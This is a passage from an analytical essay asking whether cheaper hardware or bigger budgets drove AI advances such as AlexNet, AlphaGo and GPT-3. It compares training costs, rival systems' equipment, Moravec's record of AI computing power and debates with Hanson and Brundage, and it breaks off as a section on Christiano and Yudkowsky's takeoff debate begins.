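These figures are for machines, but laboratories have also used the machines for longer. Pilz and colleagues cite growth in training time of 1.4-fold a year. Using a machine for longer costs more but does not make its operations cheaper. Including this growth lowers the share due to cheaper hardware to about 22% and raises the share due to spending to 78%, very close to the result from Epoch AI's figures for training runs. Some agreement is expected, because Pilz and colleagues took their cost formula from Cottier and colleagues and their chip data from Epoch AI. They estimate that their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and that 90% of their cost figures are within a factor of three of the true cost. They conclude that the growth came mainly from a surge in investment.

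### What the three systems cost

Epoch AI's method puts the cost of training AlexNet at about $9. Its price trend implies that a dollar bought about 5.2 × 10^16 operations in late 2012, 4.2 times fewer than in late 2017, and AlexNet used 4.7 × 10^17. The $9 covers five and a half days' use of two cards with a working life of two years, which would put the price of the two cards together at roughly $1,200. The university had to pay the full price of the cards, not just for the days of use.

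The two best-known estimates of what GPT-3 cost to train differ by a factor of about four. Li calculated that its 3.14 × 10^23 operations would take one V100 355 years at 28 trillion operations a second, and would cost $4.6 million at $1.50 an hour. Epoch AI's estimate for the same run on the same chip is $1.1 million. It uses an hourly price 2.9 times lower and assumes that training reached 35% of the chip's rated speed, compared with 25% in Li's estimate. Together, these two differences account for the whole gap.

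The $35 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero comes from *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post that works backwards from DeepMind's paper. In a shorter experiment, the program played 4.9 million games against itself in 72 hours. At about 211 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, this would have needed 1,595 machines, each with four TPUs. Google was renting out TPUs for $6.50 an hour each, so the experiment would have cost an outsider $3.0 million. The full version played 29 million games with a network twice as deep, which takes about twice as long per move, so the same calculation gives $35.4 million.

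The blog post's estimate may be too high even as a rental price. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018) quotes Google's announcement of the service, in which the $6.50 was the price for a unit with four chips. DeepMind had used an earlier generation of TPU. If the four TPUs in each of its machines were single chips, the blog post priced each chip at Google's rate for four, and the rental cost would be nearer $9 million.

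Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was also reported as saying that the hardware used to develop AlphaGo Zero cost up to $35 million. The two numbers probably match by coincidence, since he seems to have meant the purchase price. Playing 29 million games in 40 days would have taken about 5,700 TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a first-generation TPU cost Google about $5,500, so the chips alone would have cost about $31 million. Only a small part of that is attributable to one 40-day run. With servers and networking included, their depreciation method puts the run's cost at between $1 million and $2 million.

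Other estimates of what the run cost Google are similar. Epoch AI estimates $1.5 million and mentions a $2.8 million estimate by the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of its public prices, which gives about $3 million for the final run, and used $10 million as a rough total including experiments. Epoch AI thinks that its own figure is too low and that the true cost was at least half of Hassabis's $35 million. That much seems hard to justify for the final run alone, because the chips were still usable when it ended, and Hassabis's figure covered hardware that DeepMind also used for other projects.

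The table compares the three systems. The first cost column gives the value of the hardware that the final run used up, and the second gives the price of renting the hardware. Compute is in petaflop/s-days (pfs-days).

| System | Compute (pfs-days) | Hardware used up | Per pfs-day | Public rental price | Per pfs-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 0.0054 | $9 | $1,700 | no estimate | no estimate |
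| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 1,860 to 3,800 | $1.5 million | $390 to $810 | $35 million | $9,200 to $19,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3,630 | $1.1 million | $300 | $4.6 million | $1,300 |

The figure for AlphaGo Zero is a range because estimates of its training compute differ. OpenAI estimated 1,860 petaflop/s-days, but Epoch AI's cost estimate implies about twice that. If the higher estimate is right, GPT-3 used no more compute than AlphaGo Zero had nearly three years earlier.

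GPT-3's final training run cost no more than AlphaGo Zero's in any of the cost columns. A large budget can still explain GPT-3, but only relative to what laboratories had been spending on language models. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, cost far more than earlier systems in any field.

### Whether an operation became cheaper

Judging by the hardware column, the cost of an operation fell about 5.5-fold between AlexNet and GPT-3, while compute rose about 670,000-fold and the cost of the final run about 120,000-fold. By the logarithmic rule, 87% of the growth in compute came from spending. On these figures, GPT-3's budget would have bought less than a fifth as much compute at 2012 hardware prices, but still more than 100,000 times as much as AlexNet used.

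The evidence that the price of compute fell is weaker for the first five years. The hardware column's figures for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero both assume that laboratories paid the trend price, so they would show a fall whatever laboratories actually paid. Dividing Carey's $3 million by OpenAI's count of compute gives about $1,600 per petaflop/s-day for AlphaGo Zero, almost the same as for AlexNet. If those two figures are right, the whole 300,000-fold increase in compute came from extra spending.

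The rental prices are no better as evidence. They fall by a factor of 7 to 15 between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, while the trend for GPUs would give only a factor of two. Rented TPUs were expensive. AI Impacts calculated that renting one for three years cost $171,000 and gave about 1 billion operations a second per dollar, which was not competitive with the cheapest GPUs. A bought GPU on Epoch AI's trend gave about 10 billion, though the buyer also had to pay for electricity and the rest of the machine. The apparent elevenfold drop in price in the estimates collected by Sevilla and colleagues is therefore mostly a result of accounting.

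Nvidia's data-centre chips did become cheaper per operation, but partly because the operations changed. Arithmetic is faster on numbers stored in 16 binary digits than in 32, but researchers count each calculation as one operation either way. The K80 is rated at 8 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or 1.6 trillion per $1,000. The V100, released in 2018, performs about 14 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or only 1.2 trillion per $1,000. With 16-bit numbers and circuits designed for neural networks, it is rated at 112 to 125 trillion operations a second.

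Between 2014 and 2018, the price of a 32-bit operation on a new data-centre chip did not fall. The gain came from less precise arithmetic, and not all of it was usable. The rated speed rose eightfold, but Li expected shorter numbers to make image models just under twice as fast and some language models up to four times as fast.

Epoch AI found that laboratories which trained on Nvidia's gaming cards kept pace with the general trend in operations per dollar. On average, Nvidia's data-centre chips gave about 2.5 times fewer operations per dollar than the trend, although the V100 and A100 started much closer to it than earlier data-centre chips had.

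Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the premium. First, Nvidia publishes no list prices for data-centre chips, and probably asks for a high price at first because large customers will negotiate it down. Epoch AI guesses that the biggest buyers pay about half of the reported price, which would make the real premium smaller than it appears. Second, Nvidia designs these chips to exchange data quickly with one another, and a measure that counts only operations doesn't capture this.

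Training GPT-3 required fast connections between chips, which matter little for a run on two cards. Its 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and the largest GPU memory at the time was 48 gigabytes, so OpenAI had to split the network across many chips that exchanged results throughout training. Gaming cards offered the cheapest operations on the market, but they were of little use for training a model that large. This weakens the cheap-resource explanation for GPT-3, because the price of gaming cards overstates how affordable the run had become.

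## AlexNet and the computers its rivals used

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two gaming cards in a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Cards of this kind were of little use for GPT-3. His rivals in the ImageNet contest worked in company and university laboratories. If a large budget explains AlexNet, we would expect those laboratories to have had less computing equipment than he did.

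### What the contest winners ran on

The contest gives each team about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training. A program may make five guesses about each test picture, and its top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five are wrong. A team from the electronics company NEC, the University of Illinois and Rutgers won the first contest in 2010 with an error of 28.2%. The next-best team had 33.6%.

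The NEC system classified pictures in two stages, without a neural network. The first stage took measurements that engineers had designed by hand, such as the directions of edges in each small patch of a picture, and turned them into a list of up to 262,144 numbers. In the second stage, a simple classifier for each of the thousand categories learned how much weight to give each number.

Both stages needed many machines. *Large-scale Image Classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2011) reports that the first stage took 2 to 15 seconds per picture on a single processor thread, so the whole collection would have taken 27 to 208 days. The team used 20 eight-core servers instead, which took between six hours and two days for each of six sets of measurements. Twelve eight-core machines then trained the classifiers within a week. The team's contest slides, *ImageNet classification* (2010), give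 similar figures, with two or three machines working for two to seven days on each set.

According to ImageNet (2011), Xerox's European research centre won in 2011. Its researchers had by then published a system that ran on far less hardware. *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, by Sánchez and Perronnin, used one server with two four-core processors. The server took about three and a half days for each of two kinds of measurement, or about a week in all.

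The three systems compare as follows on the 2010 test pictures.

| System | Hardware | Running time | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 20 eight-core servers, then 12 eight-core machines | 6 hours to 2 days for each of six sets, then up to a week | 28.2% |
| Sánchez and Perronnin | one eight-core server | about a week | 25.7% |
| AlexNet | one computer with two gaming cards | 5 to 6 days | 17.0% |

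The servers in Lin's cluster ran at 2 GHz, and processor cores of that period could do at most eight 32-bit operations per clock cycle, so an eight-core server had a rated speed of about 128 billion operations a second. All 20 servers had a combined rated speed of about 2.6 trillion, compared with about 3.2 trillion for Krizhevsky's two cards, which sold for about $500 each when new.

AlexNet would have taken about 250 days to train on one of those servers. This estimate divides the run's 4.7 × 10^17 operations by 17% of the server's rated speed, the share OpenAI usually assumes ordinary processors reach. In principle, the 20 servers together could have finished in under two weeks, but only if the work were divided without any loss of efficiency. NEC could easily divide its measurements because no picture depends on any other, but training a neural network is harder to split between separate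 servers.

AlexNet's predecessors therefore did not spend much less. NEC's team spent more, since its 20 servers must have cost many times as much as AlexNet's two gaming cards, and Xerox's team used a more expensive machine for about as long. The budget explanation fails the first of the four checks.

AlexNet did not even need its second card to win. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also describe a version trained on a single card, with half as many filters in most of the convolutional layers. Its top-5 error was about 18.2%, which was 1.2 percentage points higher than the full version's but still more than seven points lower than that of Xerox's system. It took slightly longer to train than the full version.

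The entry that won the 2012 contest used more computing power than a single training run. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which the team had first trained on a larger collection of ImageNet pictures. Its error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next team, according to the official results (ImageNet 2012). The team's second entry, which averaged five networks and used only the supplied pictures, had an error of 16.4%. OpenAI's count of AlexNet's compute covers one network, so the winning entry took at least several times as much, but that is still a few weeks on two graphics cards.

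The experiments took much longer than the final runs. By the museum's account, Krizhevsky adjusted and retrained the network for a year. At five or six days a run, two cards can complete about 65 runs in a year, while one server would have completed a single run. The whole project therefore cost little more than the cards, electricity and a graduate student's time, and a group with an ordinary budget could have done it.

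### Graphics cards before AlexNet

Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng built the 2009 Stanford network that Sevilla and colleagues cite as an early use of graphics cards. It was larger than AlexNet, which has 60 million parameters, and using a graphics card cut its training time from several weeks to about a day. In 2010, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland used a graphics card to train large, plain networks that misread only 0.35% of a standard set of handwritten digits. A year later they were using graphics cards to train convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to. Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledge that how they split AlexNet across two cards resembles one of Cireșan's designs.

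Hinton's graduate students in Toronto began using graphics cards for image recognition in the late 2000s, according to the museum's press release, reprinted in The Manila Times (2025). Krizhevsky had already written software for training convolutional networks on Nvidia cards and used it on CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection of pictures than ImageNet. For ImageNet, he extended it to work with more than one card.

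AlexNet's training run would have been affordable well before 2012. Going by Epoch AI's price trend, the same money in 2009 would have bought graphics cards about 2.3 times slower, so the run would have taken about 13 days instead of five and a half. Memory was a tighter limit. Each of Krizhevsky's cards had 3 gigabytes, too little to hold the network. Earlier cards generally had less, so a 2009 version would have had to be smaller or use more cards.

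The data arrived later than the graphics cards. ImageNet's contest began in 2010, and Lin and colleagues write that before ImageNet there was almost no large public collection for testing image classifiers. Cheap cards and enough labelled pictures were therefore both available for about two years before someone made full use of them together. This was a short delay, during which the cards improved less than twofold.

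The difference between graphics cards and ordinary processors was much larger. The two cards had about 25 times the rated speed of one of NEC's servers. Even if the server had cost no more than the cards, the cards would have performed about 25 times as many operations per dollar, an improvement that would take more than eleven years at the trend rate. Rated speeds overstate the advantage of graphics cards on many tasks, but convolutional networks suit them well.

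The other teams could not have used the 25-fold speed-up with their methods. One of NEC's sets of measurements took up 1.37 terabytes, over 400 times the memory of one of Krizhevsky's cards. Lin and colleagues calculated that reading it from disk would take 19 hours. Sánchez and Perronnin found that, on uncompressed data, their server could keep only one of its 16 logical processors busy because the rest were waiting for data, and a faster chip would have had the same problem. They solved this by compressing the measurements 64-fold or more.

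These teams could have benefited from cheap graphics cards only by abandoning a method that was still winning contests, and none did so before AlexNet. The other five teams in the 2012 classification task all used hand-designed measurements, mostly in the form Xerox had made popular. The best entries from four of those teams had error rates between 26.2% and 29.6%, no better than Xerox's published system had achieved on the 2010 pictures.

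### Google's 16,000 processor cores

Google took a more expensive approach the same year. Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines, which had 16,000 processor cores in total. The network learned from 10 million unlabelled pictures taken from YouTube videos and became known for a unit that responded to cats. If each core was as fast as those in NEC's servers, the cluster was rated at about 256 trillion operations a second, 80 times the rated speed of Krizhevsky's two cards.

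In 2013, Adam Coates and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, trained networks as large as Google's in a couple of days on three machines with graphics cards. Google had used 1,000 servers. The machine counts are not directly comparable, because each of Coates's machines held several cards, and fast links of the kind found in scientific supercomputers connected the machines. But three such machines were within reach of a university group, unlike 1,000 servers.

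Google had a reason not to use graphics cards, which at the time held only a few gigabytes of data. A network too large for one card lost much of the speed advantage because the machine had to keep moving data on and off the card. Coates's group solved this by splitting each network across many cards, which required fast links and new software. The low price of the cards therefore helped with large networks only if people could solve this problem.

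The scores of Google's network and AlexNet do not show which was better, because Google's network learned without labels and its builders tested it on about 20,000 ImageNet categories instead of the contest's thousand. Still, larger budgets do not easily explain the 2012 advance. Google had the largest known run in image recognition and had paid a high price for its computation, but it did not produce the network that transformed the field.

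### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec (1998) writes in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to each AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) because projects kept buying cheaper machines. The 1970s price in the table is from *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his 1998 book.

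| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Digital's PDP-1 and PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Spending per machine fell several thousandfold while price-performance rose by about the same factor, so computing power per machine hardly changed. Moravec blames funding, because military support shrank at the end of the Vietnam War, and when money returned in the early 1980s, many more research groups had to share it. He also blames habit and a "lingering opinion" that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

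The freeze ended when there was no longer any use in making machines cheaper. A personal computer already cost only $1,000 in 1990, so researchers kept spending about that much and got faster machines. By Moravec's figures, the power available to individual programs reached 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998.

Computer chess was the main exception, because it progressed on money, or at least on donated machines, while most of the field waited for prices to fall. Companies such as IBM, Control Data and Cray gave chess programmers time on their best machines because the matches were good publicity. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue, when playing chess, at about 3 million MIPS, some 6,000 times his figure for a typical AI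 program a year later.

Moravec expected the wait for computing power to continue. He estimated the human brain's power at 100 million MIPS, and the best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought their owners would never use them to imitate one person when they could simulate physics. "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable", he wrote. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their hardware cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

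His $1,000 was the price at which a finished machine would be worth owning. The online commenter who connected him with AlexNet turned it into the price at which a graduate student could afford the research. Both claims assume that nobody will spend supercomputer money on unproven AI. Krizhevsky's two cards cost about $1,000 together, which fits the commenter's version almost exactly.

Graphics cards do not fit everything Moravec believed. He had seen laboratories spend years building special-purpose vision machines, and ordinary computers had caught up by the time those machines worked. In an online exchange about his paper, he named graphics hardware as a good use of specialised chips, though not an AI one, and added that the advantage might not last. Fourteen years later, the advantage had grown large. One likely reason is that video game players paid for each new generation of cards,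 so the chips improved without money from AI budgets.

### Hanson's objection

In the same exchange, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the most powerful computer any researcher had. If it was the median, the field could speed up by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the maximum, typical machines were the wrong evidence for Moravec to use, and he needed to show what the best-equipped AI laboratories had between 1960 and 1990.

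Moravec answered that the best-equipped laboratories had not done much better. Even decades of pooled AI money would not have bought and maintained a serious supercomputer. A few laboratories received a Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, but it too had the problem of parallelism, because its processors were slow to communicate. When Moravec ran his own robot program on one with 4,096 processors in 1992, he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation.

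Moravec calculated that pooling all the equipment at 1% of the research sites would have raised their computing power a hundredfold, equal to about seven years' progress if power doubles every year. But he thought the political reaction would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that even then, those sites would have had ten times as much computing power as before, so by Moravec's own logic progress would still have been faster.

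Moravec then made a small model. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year, and so does each researcher's computer. The computers start at 100 MIPS, double in power each year at the same price, and reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If ten researchers each had a $10 million supercomputer instead, they would have that power in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error to write the software. He thought that luck mattered and that more people would have more chances of it.

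Hanson pointed out that the model lacked its most important part, a rule for how discoveries depend on both researchers and machines. If extra researchers were always equally useful, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody would defend this plan, so the number of researchers and the time they have must matter.

AlexNet partly answers Hanson's first question. The most powerful AI computers in 2012, such as Google's cluster, were far ahead of the typical one, but the advance came from a machine that almost any research group could have bought. Moravec was right that cheap hardware matters because many people can try things on it. But one case can't establish that the median computer always matters more, and Deep Blue is a counterexample.

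Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and image analysis, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need too much computing power. Those researchers had instead chosen problems that seemed to need more knowledge, and Hanson saw no reason to expect cheaper computers to solve those problems. Moravec thought the researchers had underestimated how much unconscious computing lies behind human thought. AlexNet does not settle this disagreement, because image recognition was already one of Moravec's examples.

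### A flat record and a rising one

Moravec's record seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that training compute doubled every two years before 2012. Doubling at that rate for 30 years would be a 33,000-fold rise, while Moravec's record shows no increase in computer power. OpenAI's older estimates are rough, but not nearly rough enough to explain the difference.

Moravec's figure is the speed of the machine a project had, while OpenAI's is training compute, which also depends on how long the run lasted and how many machines it used. At a constant 1 MIPS, a 23-day run uses 33,000 times as much compute as a one-minute run. Early runs probably took longer than a minute, but later researchers could also combine machines. Moravec ran learning programs for weeks on a few dozen workstations during holidays. His main interest was robots, which must react immediately, so they cannot make up for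 a slow computer by running longer.

OpenAI also chose well-known learning systems, while Moravec described what the typical project could use. These differences could explain why the two records disagree, though neither source tests this. If Moravec's prices are right, OpenAI's steady trend is not evidence that budgets were steady. Training compute may have grown because researchers ran longer jobs on increasingly cheap machines.

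### What the cheap cards leave out

The cheap-resource explanation fits AlexNet better than the budget explanation. Its rivals had more expensive equipment, while the Toronto team used graphics cards that a student could afford, and could not have run its year of experiments without them. But the other teams could have bought the same cards, so the price of the cards does not explain why the Toronto team won.

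AlexNet's advance came partly from its methods. Its neurons used a simpler response function than the usual one, which let a small test network reach the same training error six times faster. If the full network sped up as much, each run would have taken about a month without the change. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. Adjusting each neuron's output according to those of its neighbours cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, as much as the second graphics card did.

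The network was also big enough to memorise its training pictures, which would have made it poor at recognising new ones. To prevent this, the team trained it on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures and used dropout, a technique recently developed in Hinton's group that randomly switches off half the neurons in some layers at each training step. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, so it was practical only on fast hardware. Because dropout and cheap computing depended on each other, it would be arbitrary to divide the improvement between them.

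The training pictures were not cheap in the same way. ImageNet holds over 15 million pictures. Its creators collected them from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Estimates of AlexNet's training cost leave out this labour. Earlier collections typically had tens of thousands of pictures, and Krizhevsky and colleagues doubted that much smaller collections were enough to recognise objects in realistic settings.

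Finally, someone had to think a neural network was worth trying. Very few machine learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public*. Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky, who was unusually good at making code run fast on graphics cards, to try one on ImageNet. Other groups had the cards, and some had the software, but apparently none of them won the 2010 or 2011 contest with a large convolutional network.

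## AlphaGo and the computers behind it

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had far more resources than AlphaGo's rivals, whereas AlexNet's builders had cheaper machines than their rivals did. But DeepMind built several programs in the AlphaGo series, and they needed very different amounts of computing, so AlphaGo is a less clear case for the budget explanation than DeepMind's advantage suggests.

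A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. The strongest programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. They simulated thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position and spent more simulations on the moves that kept winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) added two neural networks to this search. The policy network proposes promising moves, which narrows the search. The value network estimates who will win from a position, which reduces the need to play games out. These networks need several orders of magnitude more arithmetic than the simple rules in earlier programs, so AlphaGo needed GPUs during its games as well as in training.

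### The versions and their hardware

DeepMind trained the first version of AlphaGo in three stages, each on 50 GPUs. For three weeks, the policy network learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs from 28.4 million positions. It then improved for a day by playing against earlier copies of itself. Finally, the value network trained for a week on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the policy network had played against itself. The three stages add up to about 1,450 GPU-days, compared with 11 for AlexNet. Playing the 30 million games would have added about 200 GPU-days, at 3 milliseconds a move and about 200 moves a game, if the network had handled one position at a time.

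In October 2015 a version of AlphaGo running on many machines beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games, which allowed less thinking time.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues' *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) describes the later versions. The program that beat Lee Sedol had larger networks, and its value network learned from games that AlphaGo had played, in several rounds. It trained for several months on hardware that DeepMind did not specify. The next version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games against top professionals without a loss, then beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. According to its developers, Master already used the network and training method of AlphaGo Zero, with human games as a starting point, although *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as a refinement of the original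 design.

AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

The ratings in the table use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

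| Version | Final training | Hardware in play | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | 50 GPUs, about 29 days | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | 3,144 | Silver and colleagues, 2016; rating from 2017 |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | several months, hardware not stated | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | Silver and colleagues, 2017 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | hardware not stated | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | Silver and colleagues, 2017 |
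| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 40 days, 64 GPUs for adjusting the network, plus thousands of TPUs for playing games | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | Silver and colleagues, 2017 |
| AlphaZero, Go version (December 2017) | 34 hours, 5,000 TPUs for playing games and 64 newer TPUs for adjusting the network | 4 TPUs | no rating on this scale | Silver and colleagues, 2017 |

The number of TPUs that played AlphaGo Zero's training games is an inference.

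DeepMind's programs needed less hardware in matches as they became stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol 100–0, using a twelfth as many TPUs. By then, most of the computing was done during training.

Part of the improvement from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero came from better network design. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same stored set of games. Replacing the older layers with a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 rating points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Together these gains equal most of the 1,446-point gap between the two programs. But the stored games came from AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, so even the older designs learned from games that had taken thousands of TPUs to produce.

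### The rival programs

For their 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues held a tournament that included the strongest commercial Go programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, and the strongest open-source ones, Pachi and Fuego. Each program had five seconds of computing time per move.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | none | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 | none | 1,888 |
| Pachi | 16 | none | 1,298 |
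| Fuego | 16 | none | 1,148 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo on many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |

The single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When it gave its opponents four free moves at the start, it beat Crazy Stone 77% of the time and Zen 86%.

Software limits, not just small budgets, kept the rivals' processor counts low. DeepMind ran every program except the distributed AlphaGo on machines with identical specifications, and gave each the largest configuration it supported. Zen could use only eight processors, so its owners would have had to rewrite it to benefit from a larger computer.

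Team sizes also differed widely. The 2016 paper has 20 authors. Eight designed and built the search and twelve the neural networks, with some working on both. The published description of Pachi has two authors, and that of Fuego has four. According to Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), only one or two people worked on Facebook's Go program, darkforest.

Facebook had plenty of money, and the largest version of its Go program, darkforest, played on 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo. Darkforest reached 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, on KGS, a server where people and programs play Go. The programs Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan without GPUs. The comparison with AlphaGo is inexact because darkforest used only eight CPUs and was improving quickly when AlphaGo overtook it, but it suggests that a rich company needed more than chips to match AlphaGo.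 Facebook could have hired a larger team, so the difference was in how much it chose to spend on Go.

### What a university group could have had in 2015

A university group could have obtained most of what went into the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui. The human games came from KGS, an online Go server, and other researchers were already training networks to predict expert moves. Sutskever, later one of AlexNet's builders, and Vinod Nair had tried convolutional networks for this task in 2008. By 2015 the best network from another group predicted 44.4% of expert moves, compared with 57% for DeepMind's.

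The training run was not especially expensive. DeepMind did not name its GPUs, but the $500 gaming cards that Krizhevsky used and the $5,000 K80 give a plausible price range. Fifty cards would have cost $25,000 to $250,000, and the servers and network perhaps as much again. If the cards lasted two years, the run's 1,450 GPU-days would account for only about $1,000 to $10,000 of their price.

A group with fewer GPUs would have had more trouble running the experiments than the final training run. Silver and colleagues report results for at least seven policy networks that differ in size or in the information they receive about the board. If each took three weeks on 50 GPUs, those trials alone used five times as much computing as the final run. A group with eight GPUs would have needed six months for the final run and two and a half years for the seven networks. DeepMind also used DistBelief,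 Google software that outsiders did not have, to spread training over many chips.

However, eight GPUs would have been enough to play matches at a high level. The single-machine AlphaGo was rated 2,890, close to Fan Hui's 2,908 when DeepMind submitted its paper. If a university group had managed to train the same networks, it could have run a program of about professional strength on one well-equipped computer. The match version used 176 GPUs, but only for a few days of games, so a university could have rented them. It would still have needed software to run one search across many machines.

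On Epoch AI's price trend, the same training run would have cost about 2.3 times as much in late 2012, which a university could still have afforded. Few researchers had reason to try it before AlexNet made convolutional networks popular, so the resource had been available but unused for about three years. The cheap-resource explanation therefore partly explains the Fan Hui version, although DeepMind also needed a team that no earlier Go project had come close to matching.

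The case for newly cheap resources does not extend to the later versions of AlphaGo, which ran on TPUs. Google did not sell these chips and began renting them out only in 2018. Even at Epoch AI's low estimate of $1.5 million, AlphaGo Zero's final run cost 150 times the upper estimate for the Fan Hui version. At the rates of hardware improvement Epoch AI has observed, the price of computing would take 13 to 18 years to fall by that factor.

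### Why Google paid

AlphaGo's developers describe the project as research. Silver and colleagues call Go one of AI's "grand challenges" and hope that similar methods will reach human-level performance on other problems that seem intractable. They contrast AlphaGo with Deep Blue, whose developers wrote its rules for judging positions by hand. According to Brundage, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, made the same contrast in public and argued that AlphaGo represented more general progress. AlphaZero fits this aim of generality, since it uses one algorithm for three games.

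None of this explains why Google allowed such a large budget. Google may have wanted publicity, as did the companies that lent machines to chess programmers, but the participants do not say so. AlphaGo Zero's hardware may have cost $35 million, but the project cost Google less than that because other DeepMind projects used the same machines.

### Brundage's discount

Many people had described AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui as a sudden leap. Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, thought that they were comparing two different kinds of record, because a small team had built Crazy Stone and run it on a small computer, while more than a dozen leading researchers had built AlphaGo and run it on a huge one. He argued that one must allow for the extra hardware, data and effort before judging how much the methods had improved. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful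 technologies, published his analysis the day before the match with Lee Sedol began.

Hardware was his main example. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2,200 to well over 3,000 depending only on the computer, the difference between an amateur and a professional. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. He concluded that AlphaGo probably had some advantage on equal hardware, but a much smaller one than the gap between the earlier programs and AlphaGo on the large cluster.

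This probably discounts too much of AlphaGo's improvement. DeepMind gave the single-GPU version two seconds a move in its tests, whereas Crazy Stone and Zen had five in the tournament. The policy network also beat Pachi in 85% of games without any search, while Pachi simulated 100,000 games for each move. The best earlier network of this kind won 11%. Nobody ran the test Brundage wanted, darkforest against AlphaGo on the same machine.

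Brundage's argument about effort is stronger. At a meeting about a year earlier, game AI experts had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. Michael Bowling, who had helped to solve a form of poker, predicted superhuman Go within five years. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend to predict that programs would overtake people in four years, which Brundage counts as only one year off. Rémi Coulom, Crazy Stone's designer, had expected to wait about another decade, but Brundage knew of no careful survey showing that most experts agreed with Coulom. Brundage thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the reported trend, but that trend came from small teams using small machines.

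On this account, AlphaGo's jump in performance is just as large, but more of it came from spending and less from faster progress in methods, which supports the budget explanation.

Brundage also thought that delay would have made the jump larger. If someone had first tried the same methods 10 or 20 years later, cheaper hardware might have taken Go programs from amateur to superhuman level in one step. The project would probably have failed if it had been tried 10 or 20 years earlier. On this view, an overhang was building up in Go, and DeepMind used it fairly early.

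### Christiano and Yudkowsky on neglected problems

In September 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, argued about AlphaGo in a long written conversation. They were discussing takeoff speed, or how quickly AI might go from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. Christiano expected a fast but fairly continuous rise, with very useful systems appearing before transformative ones. Yudkowsky thought the decisive step could come with little economic warning.

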